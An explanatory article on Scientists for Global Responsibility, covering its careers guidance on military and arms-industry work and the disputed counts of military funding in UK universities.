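# Scientists for Global Responsibility on ethical careers and military research in UK universities

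## What Scientists for Global Responsibility is and what it counts as military work

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is a small British membership organisation that campaigns on the ethics of science and technology. Its members include natural and social scientists, engineers, IT professionals and architects. It asks people with technical training to consider who will use their work before they agree to do it. Much of its output concerns work for armed forces, defence ministries and arms companies. On its *Security and disarmament* page, SGR says it focuses on this work because weapons depend on scientists and engineers, who therefore have a special responsibility to society.

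A graduate with a job offer from an arms company may come across SGR's careers guidance. A student or governor who wants to know what a university does for the Ministry of Defence (MoD) is more likely to find SGR's studies of military funding. Universities that take military funding usually reply that the research helps national security or also has civilian uses.

### Origins, people and money

SGR grew out of the nuclear fears of the early 1980s. In 1981 Mike Pentz, a physics professor at the Open University, advertised a conference in *New Scientist* for scientists who wanted to challenge the threat of nuclear war, and more than 100 people came. They formed Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, whose members wrote *London After the Bomb*, a book on what a nuclear attack would do to the city. It sold about 28,000 copies. The group reconsidered its purpose when the Cold War ended, according to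 SGR's *20 years of Scientists for Global Responsibility* (2012). On 21 June 1992 it merged with Electronics and Computing for Peace and Psychologists for Peace to form SGR, which took on environmental questions as well as weapons. SGR now lists its principles as openness, accountability, peace, social justice and environmental sustainability.

SGR remains small. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 562 members and supporters at the end of February 2026 and an income of £80,828 for the year, including £55,999 from grants and £15,387 from subscriptions. The staff list has six people, one of them on a fixed-term contract, but core wages, including national insurance and pensions, came to only £36,693, which pays for part-time hours. Subscriptions, the annual appeal and donations together raised about £23,600, roughly half of SGR's core costs, although some of the appeal money arrived too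 late for that year's accounts.

Stuart Parkinson has been executive director since 2003. According to SGR's *Staff and Directors*, he was studying physics and electronic engineering when an industrial placement on military projects made him question that career, and he turned to climate research. In autumn 2026 SGR advertised for a new executive director at 15 hours a week, for a salary of about £16,850 (£42,123 pro rata). Applications closed on 9 November and interviews were due in the week of 23 November. On 24 November SGR's *News* page still carried the advertisement and had no announcement of a successor.

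SGR became a company limited by guarantee in March 2023. Members elected the first six directors, but the board now appoints new ones, according to the minutes SGR (2025) circulated for its annual meeting. Members can still elect advisers, who have no vote. Marion Hersh, a senior lecturer in biomedical engineering at Glasgow University and a long-standing SGR member, has been an adviser since October 2025. She has published research on the ethics of military work, and her connection to SGR is relevant to anyone reading it.

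SGR holds that a funder's money can tilt a university department towards the funder's outlook, and it applies a version of this argument to its own funding. *Our policy on sources of funding* rules out money from armed forces, defence ministries and their agencies, and from arms and fossil fuel corporations. SGR's funders are mostly charitable trusts. In 2025–26 the Network for Social Change Charitable Trust gave £20,000 for a project on the military's role in science education, and the Marmot Charitable Trust gave £15,000 for work on armed forces and climate change. Earlier funders include The Left in the European Parliament, a political group, and Declassified UK, a news outlet critical of British foreign policy. There is no obvious reason why a campaign group should be immune to its funders' influence, but SGR publishes what each funder gave, so readers can take the funders into account.

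SGR's *Affiliations and collaborations* page lists the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* list also includes SGR. SGR says it does not necessarily endorse everything its partners say. Campaign Against Arms Trade and the Nuclear Information Service, whose studies of universities SGR often cites, are separate organisations with their own methods and figures.

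### Careers guidance and studies of military influence

The careers work began before SGR existed, when Scientists Against Nuclear Arms published a booklet called *Your Career and the Arms Industry* in 1991. SGR took up the subject in 1999 with a broader project that also covered climate change, animal experiments and the chemical industry. SGR's *Ethical careers in science and technology* page lists the ten publications that followed. According to SGR (2022), people took about 50,000 copies over 15 years.

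According to SGR's *A Brief History*, the organisation began researching the military in 2003 and produced its first report two years later. Chris Langley wrote the report, *Soldiers in the Laboratory*, to document the military's power over the direction of science, engineering and technology, and SGR launched it in Parliament in January 2005. The table draws on those pages and on SGR's *Military influence project*, a list of outputs.

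| Date | Careers guidance | Military influence on science |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Introductory booklet, *An ethical career in science and technology?* | |
| 2003–04 | Five briefings, including one on space careers and the military | Project begins (2003) |
| 2005 | | *Soldiers in the Laboratory* |
| 2006 | Four more publications, including *Scientists or soldiers?* | *Scientists or soldiers?* belongs to this project too |
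| 2007 | | *More Soldiers in the Laboratory*, an update |
| 2008 | | *Behind Closed Doors*, on universities |
| 2013 | | *Offensive Insecurity*, on the aims of UK military research |
| 2021 | Globally Responsible Careers in STEM (GRC-STEM), an online resource | Articles on universities, including one on autonomous weapons |
| 2025–26 | Promotion of the careers resources to students | Articles on universities, schools and the arms industry |

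SGR's last listed report on military influence dates from 2013. After that, it mostly published articles and gave talks on the subject, while its larger reports covered the carbon emissions of armed forces and, more recently, of football and the Winter Olympics. In September 2025, SGR made military involvement in education a separate project again and hired a campaigner, Laura Shewan, for nine months. By the end of February 2026, it had spent £9,601 on the project, out of a total expenditure of £78,261.

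### What counts as military

Military work means employment or research whose funder, customer or intended user is an armed force, a defence ministry or an arms company. Government and industry normally say "defence" instead of "military", but critics avoid that term because much of what British companies make is exported for use in other countries' wars or to control protests there.

SGR has always counted companies as part of the military. In *Soldiers in the laboratory*, a talk given in Brighton, Langley (2006) said that the military consists of "government departments, corporations and others". An arms company, then, is a firm that makes weapons or military equipment, whether or not it also sells civilian products. SGR uses a narrower definition when it decides whose donations to refuse, counting only corporations that earn "a large fraction" of their income from weapons or other military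 equipment and services. The policy gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether a firm with a quarter of its sales in the military market would count.

Military R&D is research and development funded to produce military technology or knowledge. In slides for a London talk, SGR (2016) used the term for MoD spending alone. It put arms companies' own R&D spending at a few hundred million pounds, a smaller and less certain sum than the MoD's. Studies of universities usually include grants from arms companies, but the national total for military R&D excludes company money, so the university figure is not simply part of the national one.

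Dual-use research has results that can serve both civilian and military purposes. It can also be military work, because that label depends on who is paying for the research, buying its results or waiting to use them.

Two cases show where these definitions are hard to apply. Suppose an engineer designs turbine blades for civil jet engines at a company that also makes engines for fighter aircraft. Rolls-Royce is one such company, and Parkinson (2015), in *Military-university collaborations in the UK*, names it alongside BAE Systems as a major arms corporation. The job is military work if judged by its funder, because an arms company pays the salary, but not if judged by its customer and user, because airlines buy the engines and carry passengers with them. Civil engines can also have military users, however. The Royal Air Force's Voyager tanker, a military version of the Airbus A330, flies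 on Rolls-Royce's civil Trent engines. Whether someone could take the job therefore depends more on their particular objection than on whether it is labelled military. Someone who objects to building weapons could reasonably take it, but someone who objects to strengthening an arms company could not.

The other case is an academic who trains software to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs. A research council pays most of the cost and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MoD's research agency, pays the rest. The same software could find stranded cars after a flood. Dstl's contribution makes this military work, even if its share is small and the academic's intentions are peaceful. It is less clear whether the whole project is military R&D, because Dstl presumably wants a military result but the research council may only want better computer vision. Anyone who adds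 up military funding must decide whether to count the whole project or only Dstl's part, and the first figure can be several times the second.

Universities often defend such projects as dual-use. Parkinson accepts that research can have several applications but argues that a military one becomes much more likely when a military body provides key funding. That is plausible, since a sponsor normally has a use in mind and is well placed to act on the results. But he cites no study that follows projects to their eventual use, and one of his examples is ambiguous. The Institute of Shock Physics at Imperial College London received part of its funding from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment to study shock waves and extreme pressures. Such work improves the understanding of explosions, including nuclear ones, but can also help with earthquakes.

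A university may apply a different test. The University of Warwick's *Ethical assurance principles for research* acknowledge that some partners work in both civilian and military fields, which could lead to dual-use applications, and address this risk through compliance with UK export controls. Those controls govern which technologies may go to which countries and organisations. They do not restrict a project for the British government, so the vehicle-recognition work would pass Warwick's test, although SGR would count it as military. SGR refuses both the military and fossil fuel industries, while Warwick is stricter about fossil fuels and says it will typically not take research money from companies that aim to extract or refine them.

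### How military money reaches a university

Most public money for military science in Britain comes from the Ministry of Defence (MoD), and most of it never reaches universities. According to Parkinson's 2015 account, the bulk goes directly to arms companies and much of the rest to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Universities receive money as contractors and partners of these bodies. Engineering departments get the largest share, with significant amounts going to computing, physics, mathematics and chemistry. The university work is mainly applied. It is generally unclassified because government and company laboratories do the secret work themselves.

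Universities receive military funding most directly through contracts or grants from the MoD or Dstl. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which develops, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, funds research separately. It has paid for individual projects and for centres such as the one at Imperial, and in the early 2010s it had a "strategic alliance" with five universities: Bristol, Cambridge, Cranfield, Heriot-Watt and Imperial. A contractor ran AWE at the time; the MoD took it back into full public ownership in 2021.

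Arms companies also fund universities directly. Parkinson names BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Some of this money goes to projects that a research council also funds. BAE Systems and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of academic engineering, jointly paid more than £6 million for FLAVIIR, a programme in which ten universities studied the aerodynamics of drones. Anyone who searches a university's records only for arms companies will find BAE's share of such a project but miss the council's.

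Doctoral training centres can mix funds in a similar way. A research council pays for a group of PhD students, and outside partners sponsor some of the places, often helping to choose the topic or providing a supervisor. A student can therefore be sponsored by an arms company without having applied to one.

Foreign defence ministries, above all the US Department of Defense, are another source of funding. When Parkinson wrote, researchers had studied this funding less closely than funding from British sources, but the sums can be large. In May 2023 *The Scotsman* reported £34 million in Pentagon funding for Scottish universities, in a story that SGR lists among the coverage of its work. In July 2026 the MoD and 35 universities set up the Defence Universities Alliance.

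No public register lists all these payments, so campaigners and journalists rely heavily on freedom of information requests. UK universities, like other public bodies, must release information they hold when they receive such a request, unless an exemption applies. Anyone can send one in writing, without giving a reason, and the university normally has 20 working days to answer. It may refuse if disclosure would damage national security or commercial interests, or if the search would cost too much. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner or, in Scotland, to a separate commissioner. Private arms companies have no such duty, which is one reason researchers ask universities instead.

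Few finance offices mark a grant as "military", so the requester usually has to supply a list of funders, and the total leaves out money from any company not on the list. The legal right to request information has not guaranteed an answer. In its 2007 update, two years after the right came into force, SGR complained that detailed data was difficult to get, according to its *Reports and briefings* page. Parkinson blames incomplete records and, in some cases, outright obstruction by administrators. When Campaign Against Arms Trade asked leading research universities for figures for a 2012 study, six of them, including Manchester and University College London, refused or were unable to provide any. A university may therefore be missing from such a table only because it did not give a figure.

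## Deciding whether to take a military or arms-industry job

SGR leaves people to decide for themselves whether to accept a particular job. Its current guidance, Globally Responsible Careers in STEM (GRC-STEM), is a free set of worksheets and web pages that help people work out their own limits. Jan Maskell, an occupational psychologist, developed it for job-seekers, teachers and careers advisers, according to SGR's *Announcing Globally Responsible Careers in STEM* (2021). Users consider their personal needs, the work, the employer and a set of global issues, then write career principles, a list of what they will and will not do at work.

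### The self-assessment

SGR's *Globally Responsible Careers in STEM Self-Assessment* begins by having job-seekers rate the importance of salary, working hours, location, having a formal job, and the balance between work and private life. They rate each from 1 ("not important") to 4 ("extremely important") and write a few lines about it. Under salary, SGR asks separately how much they need to earn and how much they want to earn, which helps when an arms company offers the highest salary. Job-seekers then review their skills and qualifications.

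The job-seeker then rates the work itself on the same four-point scale. The headings include its purpose, how large its impact is, the chance to develop a specialism, and whether a professional body with an ethical code covers it.

The part on employers has ten headings, two of which matter most for military work. Under "products and services", SGR asks how much the job-seeker cares about what an employer's products "could potentially be used for", which also covers civilian products with military uses. It also asks whether they would accept a role that might help to change the organisation from the inside. Under "funding sources", it asks whether they would work for an organisation with money from an unethical source. That question would apply to a Dstl-funded university project, even though a university is not an arms company.

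All these ratings measure how much something matters to the job-seeker. The sheet has no scale for rating employers, so the job-seeker must find out separately who buys the product, who uses it and whether new staff can choose their projects.

### Issues and career principles

SGR's *Globally Responsible Careers in STEM Guide to the Issues* sorts the 17 UN Sustainable Development Goals, which SGR uses as its list of global issues, into eight groups, each with short notes and a list of careers. The guide mentions weapons or military spending in six of them. Under goals 16 and 17, on peace and partnerships, SGR defines militarism as the belief that a nation should keep and use a strong military "to expand its interests", and blames it for poverty, environmental damage and terrorism, among other things. Someone who wants a strong military only to deter an attack is not a militarist by this definition.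 The guide does not discuss national defence, so it offers that person little help.

The careers SGR lists under those two goals include cyber security analyst and data analyst, and military employers recruit both. The University of Exeter's *Armed Forces* careers page, for example, lists cybersecurity among the civilian defence roles open to graduates. SGR's *Globally Responsible Careers in STEM Career Paths* has no warning about military employers in either entry, although it advises chemical engineers to think carefully before they enter oil and gas, pharmaceuticals or plastics. A computing graduate therefore can't assume that SGR approves of every employer offering a job on the peace list.

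A job-seeker writes career principles by completing six sentences. One begins "I will not", and the others cover what they will do, would consider, value most in a career, feel responsible for, and would or would not compromise on. The downloadable worksheet puts this step before the guide to the issues, while the web version, SGR's *Career principles* (2021), puts it after. The web order makes more sense for anyone who has not yet thought about military work.

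SGR's example includes "I will not work for an arms manufacturer". The wording is clear but may not match a person's actual objection. It rules out designing civil jet engines at Rolls-Royce but allows a job at the MoD or Dstl, and arguably a PhD sponsored by an arms company. Someone who objects to weapons could instead write "I will not design or test weapons", and someone who objects to the money could name the funders they would refuse.

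Kirsten, a contributor to SGR's *Case study* (2021) of a career in climate consultancy, suggests listing everything you want from a job, marking the "non-negotiables", and walking away from any employer that will not accept them. The invented example below shows why that matters.

A machine-learning graduate gives a weight of 4 to products and 3 each to salary, location and expertise. An arms firm offers good pay, the right city and specialist work. A hospital in the same city offers a data job whose product the graduate approves of, but the pay is lower and the work is more routine.

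| What matters | Weight | Arms firm | Hospital data post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and services | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Salary | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 7 |

Adding the points favours the arms firm, even though the graduate gave products the highest weight on the scale. The principle "I will not work for an arms manufacturer" rules the firm out whatever the total. SGR's sheet does not require a total, and using one can count the same objection twice. If the graduate also rated funding sources at 3 and the hospital met that test, the hospital would win by 10 to 9, even though the extra line might only repeat an objection already counted.

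If the graduate decides that the objection is not absolute, it does not belong under "I will not", and the better pay and training are legitimate reasons to take the job.

### The 2006 briefing

SGR's older guidance steered readers away from military work more directly. *Scientists or soldiers?* (Langley, 2006), an eight-page briefing, discusses how Britain's position as a major military power affects research, teaching and new technology. According to SGR's summary, it also gives tips on avoiding military work and describes alternatives such as peace-building, disarmament and cleaner energy. GRC-STEM instead starts from the reader's own wishes, so two people can complete it honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same arms company.

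The open method suits someone who is undecided, and it is harder to dismiss as propaganda. But the older briefings were better at warning readers about military links they might not expect. *Unscrambling a space career from military forces* (Webb, 2004) did this for space technology, where the links can be covert. GRC-STEM's entries for data analysts and cyber security analysts have no such warning.

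Langley also wanted scientists to do more than choose their own jobs. In his Brighton talk a few months after the briefing, he urged his audience to question where, how and why research programmes take military funding, and to lobby people who could change this.

### People who turned down military work, or some of it

*Critical Paths* (Parkinson and Spedding, 2006) collects twelve accounts of ethical careers. Several concern the military and are more complicated than the booklet's description of them as "inspiring" suggests.

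Laurence Kenney, a mechanical engineer, moved into the design of walking aids partly to get away from military projects. In late 2002 he was helping to prepare a bid for EU funding to develop artificial limbs and footwear for diabetic patients. One partner was an Israeli company that made navigation systems for guided weapons. Kenney saw the case for helping such a company diversify, but he thought this one was unlikely to leave the arms market and might use the research in its military products. He withdrew, and lost some publications and a project on his CV as a result. His colleagues were supportive, and the consequences were much less serious than he had feared. Later he joined a 26-partner project on medical implants despite a similar worry about its motion sensors, and raised it with the coordinator instead of leaving.

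Wendy Maria Phelps had less freedom to choose. An American electrical engineer from a low-income family, she wrote software during an internship at an aerospace organisation without being told what it was for. She kept hearing people in the corridors talk about missile guidance and decided against the aerospace industry. She then took a civilian job with the US Navy because she feared financial insecurity, and spent three unhappy years there supporting sensors that tracked submarines. Her next job, at a non-military agency, did not excite her either. After several more years and another change of employer, she moved into energy regulation.

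Karl Brazier's case is the closest to present-day AI work. He specialised in data mining, or finding patterns in large sets of data. At Liverpool University he avoided any significant part in military and oil projects through "a combination of luck and manoeuvring". He then took a large pay cut for a research job at the University of East Anglia that was closer to his specialism. The lead researcher was coy about the application, and Brazier learned only when he started that the partner was the British Army. He stayed because the project predicted which recruits were likely to injure themselves in training and might spare some of them harm. But he found that many other uses of data mining were in the military, surveillance or similar fields, and he took a break from research, later accepting a temporary job in insurance. An applicant could have asked who the partner was before accepting the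 research job.

SGR returns to this kind of account in *Alternatives to militarism during your scientific career* (2026), three video interviews that it dates to 7 December 2026. Anna Stavrianakis discusses investigating the arms trade, and Suda Perera analysing how societies move from war to peace. The third interview follows Parkinson "from arms engineer to climate scientist". After the student placement that put him off military work, he took a PhD in the mathematical modelling of climate change at Lancaster University and then a research post at Surrey, according to SGR's staff page. He gave up a likely career in the arms industry before it had begun. Leaving is harder for an engineer of 45 with a mortgage and fifteen years of specialist experience, and none of these accounts covers that situation.

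### Does the work do harm?

SGR argues against taking military work on the grounds that it contributes to harm, that much of it serves attack more than defence, and that the same skills could do more good elsewhere.

Weapons kill people, and the engineers who design them do not choose who buys them or which wars they are used in. Langley pointed out in Brighton that BAE Systems sold to 130 countries. A weapon can also stay in service for decades, under governments that nobody could foresee when the engineer took the job. LSE's *Military Recruitment* describes the armed forces as a "morally risky occupation", because their members face a heightened risk of taking part in serious wrongdoing. The briefing is about soldiers, but weapons designers also face this risk, though they are less directly involved.

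It applies much less to some other military jobs. A scientific adviser interviewed in Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Exploiting science and technology for defence* (2024) said good science improves the safety of people on the front line. The American Chemical Society's *Military Science & Technology* careers page lists medical treatments and food preservation alongside new weapons. Both sources present military careers favourably, but such jobs clearly exist, and Brazier's was one. These jobs still help an armed force operate, so they are a better fit for someone who objects to making weapons than for someone who objects to the force itself.

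The most awkward objection to refusing such a job is that someone else will take it. If the company hires an equally good engineer a week later, the refusal has prevented nothing. This often happens with graduate posts that have many applicants, but less often with jobs that need rare skills, where a refusal can delay a project or make it more expensive. The objection also doesn't apply to people who do not want to take part in killing, whatever others do. Kenney meant his withdrawal both as a public statement of disapproval and as a way to sleep easier, and neither purpose depended on stopping the company. But someone who refuses a job purely to reduce the number of weapons will probably have little effect, and perhaps none.

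### Attack, defence and Ukraine

In *Offensive Insecurity* (2013), SGR used data from the MoD and other government sources to estimate that around 76 per cent of British military R&D was for offensive purposes. SGR's *Offensive security* repeats this figure. The classification depends on "force projection", the ability to fight far from home. In *A new phase for 'offensive insecurity'?*, Parkinson (2016) recalled that SGR had criticised the government's 2010 strategy for emphasising force projection while giving little attention to the roots of conflict.

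The 76 per cent figure depends on judgements about what equipment is mainly for. A strike aircraft, for example, can bomb a distant country or stop an invading army. Reclassifying a few expensive aircraft or submarine programmes would change the figure a great deal. It is also a share of money and more than a decade old, so it does not mean that three in four military jobs today involve offensive weapons. An applicant learns more by asking what the particular team makes and who has ordered it.

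Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made SGR's argument harder to make. When *Offensive Insecurity* came out, its co-author Barnaby Pace complained, in SGR's *New SGR report uncovers aggressive focus of UK military research and development*, that billions still went on equipment "more suited to the Cold War". Ukraine has since needed large quantities of artillery, armoured vehicles and air defence to resist the invasion, and has used long-range missiles against Russian supply lines. Engineers who make these weapons for Ukraine, or to deter an attack on a NATO member, can reasonably say they are defending people.

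SGR (2022) replied in its journal that Europe's rising military spending raises the risk of further confrontation, takes money from cutting carbon emissions and adds to pollution, because armies are large emitters. SGR's longer-term alternative is "sustainable security", which means dealing with causes of conflict such as climate change, competition for resources and economic injustice. These are serious arguments about how much Europe should spend, but they don't address what a country should fight with once it has been invaded, so they are a weak reason to refuse a job on air defence. But the case of Ukraine does little to justify working on weapons for export to a government that is likely to use them against civilians.

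### Better uses of the same skills

Langley argued that work on climate change, clean energy, clean water and poverty needs scientists, and that many of these fields receive little money compared with military objectives. Poorly funded fields also have fewer jobs, so they are harder to enter. Brazier won funding for a project on whether people could afford to heat their homes, which he considered a good use of data mining, but the project was short and he had no follow-up in place. American students face a similar conflict. *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism* (2026) cites research showing that their wish to do good and their wish for a stable career complicate their views on military ties.

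The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, objects that military research benefits civilians too. Its *Strategic defence security review response* (2015) reported that the British defence industry directly employed 162,400 people, more than a fifth of them in R&D, and that it contributed about £8.2 billion to the economy in 2013. It added that people trained in government security work take their skills elsewhere, as when former GCHQ engineers founded the analytics company Ripjar. This shows that others can benefit from those skills, but not that the same people and money would have produced less in medicine or energy. SGR's argument depends on that comparison, and SGR has not made it in figures either. Someone with two job offers can more easily compare the jobs themselves.

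### Who is left if the scrupulous leave?

Ketra Schmitt, editor-in-chief of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, argues in her editorial *Ethical Defense Research?* (2025) that people with ethical concerns should engage with defence research, and asks who is "left in the room" if they all stay away. She notes that world military spending is about $2.4 trillion, and that Ukraine spends the largest share of its budget or economy on defence. Countries need security, she argues, and someone has to make sure they spend this money well. She accepts that companies profit from war and may push governments towards it, but thinks this makes critics inside the field more necessary.

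Schmitt respects the opposite choice. She cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who worked on anti-aircraft targeting in the Second World War and later refused all military-funded research, which hurt his career and reputation. She also calls accepting defence money "more fraught" than the research itself, and admits that her hope of steering military agencies may be naive.

Her argument is strongest for the people she mainly has in mind, who study the ethical, legal and social effects of technology and can sometimes do so without military funding. A junior programmer with a component to deliver has much less influence, but an honest engineer can still make a difference. *Design safe lethal munitions handling equipment*, from the American engineers' professional society NSPE, describes a military supplier that for years had not carried out a key test in the way its contract required.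 An employee uncomfortable enough to report this could prevent an accident.

This objection conflicts with the claim that refusing a job changes nothing. If an equally careful person takes the job instead, the field does not become less conscientious. If the replacement is less careful, the refusal does have an effect, possibly a bad one. Which is more likely depends on how much discretion the job allows.

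*Critical Paths* gives some reason to doubt that objectors can change an institution from inside. In 1988 Sue Mayer, a lecturer at Bristol University's veterinary school, joined a campaign against an MoD-funded project on a bacterium that causes pneumonia in humans. The researchers said the work would help with protective clothing, while critics feared it could help make a biological weapon. Fifty staff signed a petition, but the university did not give way and Mayer resigned. The university's Senate later rejected a proposal for an ethics committee. Parkinson and Spedding chose the case, so it is weak evidence of how often protest fails. Anyone who plans to reform an arms company from within should still ask, before joining, whether staff can refuse a project and what happened to those who did.

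### Whether the guidance changes choices

SGR's *New ethical careers briefings tackle military and corporate involvement in science* (2006) reports that SGR had distributed more than 8,500 copies of its careers publications by January 2006. The eventual total was about 50,000. These figures show demand, but not how many people read the booklets or turned down a job because of them. *Critical Paths* cites a National Union of Students survey in which 79% of respondents did not want to work for a company with a poor ethical record. This is also weak evidence, because it is easy to say that before having a job offer to turn down.

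SGR appears never to have checked where its readers went to work. A useful study would compare people who completed the GRC-STEM worksheets with similar students who did not, and record their jobs a few years later.

The people in *Critical Paths* mostly describe other influences. Kenney credits a sociologist's lectures on the ethics of technology, among other events in his life. Phelps's account comes closest to supporting SGR's present method. Before she moved into energy regulation, she spent six months at a careers centre doing exercises on her skills, values and ideal workplace. The exercises were not SGR's, however, and she also had the support of a new Quaker community while California was entering an energy crisis.

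## Counting military money in university research and testing its influence

Published counts of military money in British universities range from about £23 million a year to about £320 million. Much of the gap comes from what each compiler included. Some count only money from arms companies, others add money from government bodies, and the largest total also includes universities' own investments.

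### How to make a count

For a 2012 count, Dina Rickman, a journalist at the Huffington Post, sent freedom of information requests to the 24 universities of the Russell Group, which receive around two-thirds of Britain's research funding. She asked how much each had received between 2008 and 2011 from the MoD, its research and nuclear weapons agencies, and a list of companies. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) analysed the answers and put the total at at least £83 million, according to its *Top UK universities accept millions in arms company funding*.

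The total depends heavily on which funders are counted. These requests excluded foreign governments and foreign arms companies but included Rolls-Royce, which gave at least £36.8 million. Only about a quarter of Rolls-Royce's sales in 2011 were military, and no university separated civil projects from military ones. If only a quarter of Rolls-Royce's research money was military too, the £83 million total would fall to about £55 million.

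Rolls-Royce is just as prominent in other counts. According to CAAT (2024), Sheffield received £47 million from six arms companies between 2013 and 2020, including £33.8 million from Rolls-Royce. The company also gave most of the roughly £17 million that the news site openDemocracy found Oxford had received over five years, according to Cherwell's *Oxford University receives millions of pounds from arms companies*.

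There may be no true split between civil and military research. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2008), SGR's main study of universities, Langley, Parkinson and Webber report that they asked Rolls-Royce for one. The company called it "impractical" because its university centres study problems such as noise and aerodynamics well before anyone adapts the results for a product. The same difficulty applies to Boeing, which also builds airliners, and GKN, which made car parts.

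SGR counted all the money from such firms. It argued that a company whose military sales are large, both in amount and as a share of its income, will probably put its university research to some military use. This argument supports calling the total "money from arms companies", but not "money for military research". SGR also pointed out that military products draw on civil research, which its count leaves out, so the total could be too high or too low as a measure of military research funding.

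The next step is to choose the universities, since a Russell Group average is a poor guide to a small teaching university. *Study War No More* (2007), by CAAT and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian peace group, covered the Russell Group and six other universities chosen for relevance or geographical balance, according to CAAT's *Universities accepting millions of pounds from arms companies, study shows* (2007). The study found more than 1,900 projects worth at least £725 million over six years, as Christian Today's *Universities accepting millions of pounds from arms companies* reported. More than half of that sum came from a single 22-year contract at Cranfield University, worth £380 million, which SGR excluded before calculating an average.

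The next step is to send freedom of information requests, some of which fail, as six of Rickman's did. In May 2025 someone asked the University of East Anglia for every research project that arms companies or military bodies had funded since 2017. The university confirmed that it held the information but said it had no central record. Searching its more than 55,000 postgraduate research files at a minute each would take 916 hours, according to the University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-149 Research funded by arms trade companies* (2025). Section 12 of the Freedom of Information Act allows a university to refuse a request if the work would cost more than £450, equivalent to 18 hours. Two weeks later the university refused a request about MoD and Dstl money on the same ground, according to its *FOI_25-161 Defence or security research funding and partnerships* (2025).

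The requester resubmitted the first request for the research office's records alone and received a partial answer on 1 July. According to the University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-166 Defence and security funded research* (2025), the university withheld other details under section 41, which protects information obtained in confidence. Anyone planning a similar request could save several weeks by starting with the research office, though the answer may leave out PhD projects. A refusal on cost grounds doesn't show that the university received a large sum, because the 55,000 files might contain hundreds of relevant projects or only a few.

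Grant databases fill some of the gaps. SGR searched the records of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) for projects with corporate partners. In 2007 it found £59.2 million of EPSRC money in projects with Rolls-Royce, £84.7 million with QinetiQ and £79.1 million with BAE Systems. The total is £223 million, but this may count some projects twice if they had two of the companies as partners. The money also came from public funds, not from the companies.

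Declassified UK's *£1 billion subsidy for arms company exposed* (2024) has the same problem on a larger scale. EPSRC had awarded about £933 million since 1994 to university projects involving BAE, and the article treats the whole sum as a subsidy to the company. The sum includes about £80 million for quantum technology at Birmingham. EPSRC-funded research is published openly, so civilian companies can use it too. The £933 million is the public funding for all the research in which BAE took part, and BAE could have gained much less than that. UK Research and Innovation, EPSRC's parent body, replied that it funds collaboration with industry to advance knowledge and support prosperity.

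Consortia can inflate a total further. If all ten universities in FLAVIIR, a drone programme worth more than £6 million, reported its full value, their answers would add up to more than £60 million. Researchers can avoid this by asking each university for its own share and matching project titles across the replies. MoD money that passes through an arms company can also be counted twice, because it can appear in both the ministry's records and the company's.

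Finally, the compiler chooses how many universities to divide the total by. Eighteen universities answered Rickman, including the London School of Economics, which reported no military funding. Averaged over those 18 universities and three years, £83 million comes to about £1.5 million per university per year. Dividing by all 24 gives less than £1.2 million, but this treats the six that supplied no figures as having received nothing.

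### *Behind Closed Doors* and the official figure

SGR first estimated national spending in *Soldiers in the Laboratory* (2005), which put military spending on British R&D at about £2.7 billion in 2003–04. Nearly all of it came from the MoD, which accounted for 30% of all public R&D spending. SGR wanted the government to move between a third and a half of the military R&D budget to civil work on peacebuilding, poverty and the environment.

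For *Behind Closed Doors*, Langley and colleagues studied 16 universities, nine that they already knew received significant military funding and seven picked at random from the rest. They sent freedom of information requests to 14 and obtained usable figures from 13, mostly for 2005–06. They covered funding from the MoD, Dstl, the Department of Trade and Industry (where a project might have military interest) and seven companies: BAE Systems, Boeing, GKN, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, QinetiQ and Rolls-Royce. They left research council grants out of the university totals.

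Cambridge received the most, £4.79 million, followed by Imperial College London with £4.43 million. Bournemouth received £44,000, mainly for degree courses designed for the funder. The 13 totals average about £1.8 million. SGR reported an average of about £2.1 million, which included money from the US Department of Defense. It estimated this US funding at around £30 million a year across the country.

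The latest official figure for military funding was £44 million across all British universities in 2004, an average of less than £400,000 each. SGR concluded that official statistics might understate this funding "possibly by as much as five times". In *Military has £210m research stake claim*, published in *Times Higher Education*, Corbyn (2008) reported the estimate as a national total of up to £210 million.

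That total depends on treating the 13 universities as typical, which they were not. The seven known recipients for which there are figures average about £3 million, while the six random ones average about £440,000, not far above the official average. If Britain had nine universities at £3 million and 91 at £440,000, the national total would be about £67 million, roughly one and a half times the official figure, or £97 million with the American money. Six universities are too few for a precise estimate, and a few more recipients as large as Cranfield would raise the total. But SGR's data do not support a fivefold gap. SGR acknowledged that its sample included many large recipients but called the discrepancy "very disturbing".

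*Study War No More* is better evidence that the official figure was too low. Even without the big Cranfield contract, the 26 universities it covered received more than £58 million a year, above the official total for the whole country. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, since the study also counted EPSRC's contributions to military projects.

The MoD told Corbyn that it had confidence in the official statistics. It said that it knew what it spent on direct contracts but did not gather details of subcontracts centrally, because the information would be of no practical use and poor value for the taxpayer. If the ministry pays BAE and BAE pays a university, the ministry's records may therefore not show the university's share. This partly supports SGR's complaint but does not show how large the missing sum is.

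### The 2015 update and the newest totals

By 2015, SGR, CAAT and the Nuclear Information Service had together examined 59 universities, nearly half of those in Britain. According to Parkinson, all but one had received some military funding since 2000. One of the studies found that more than 50 universities had taken money from the Atomic Weapons Establishment alone between 2010 and 2012. Military links of some kind are common, but many are slight. By Rickman's count, Durham received £67,000 over three years and Imperial received £15.2 million, yet both count equally among the 59.

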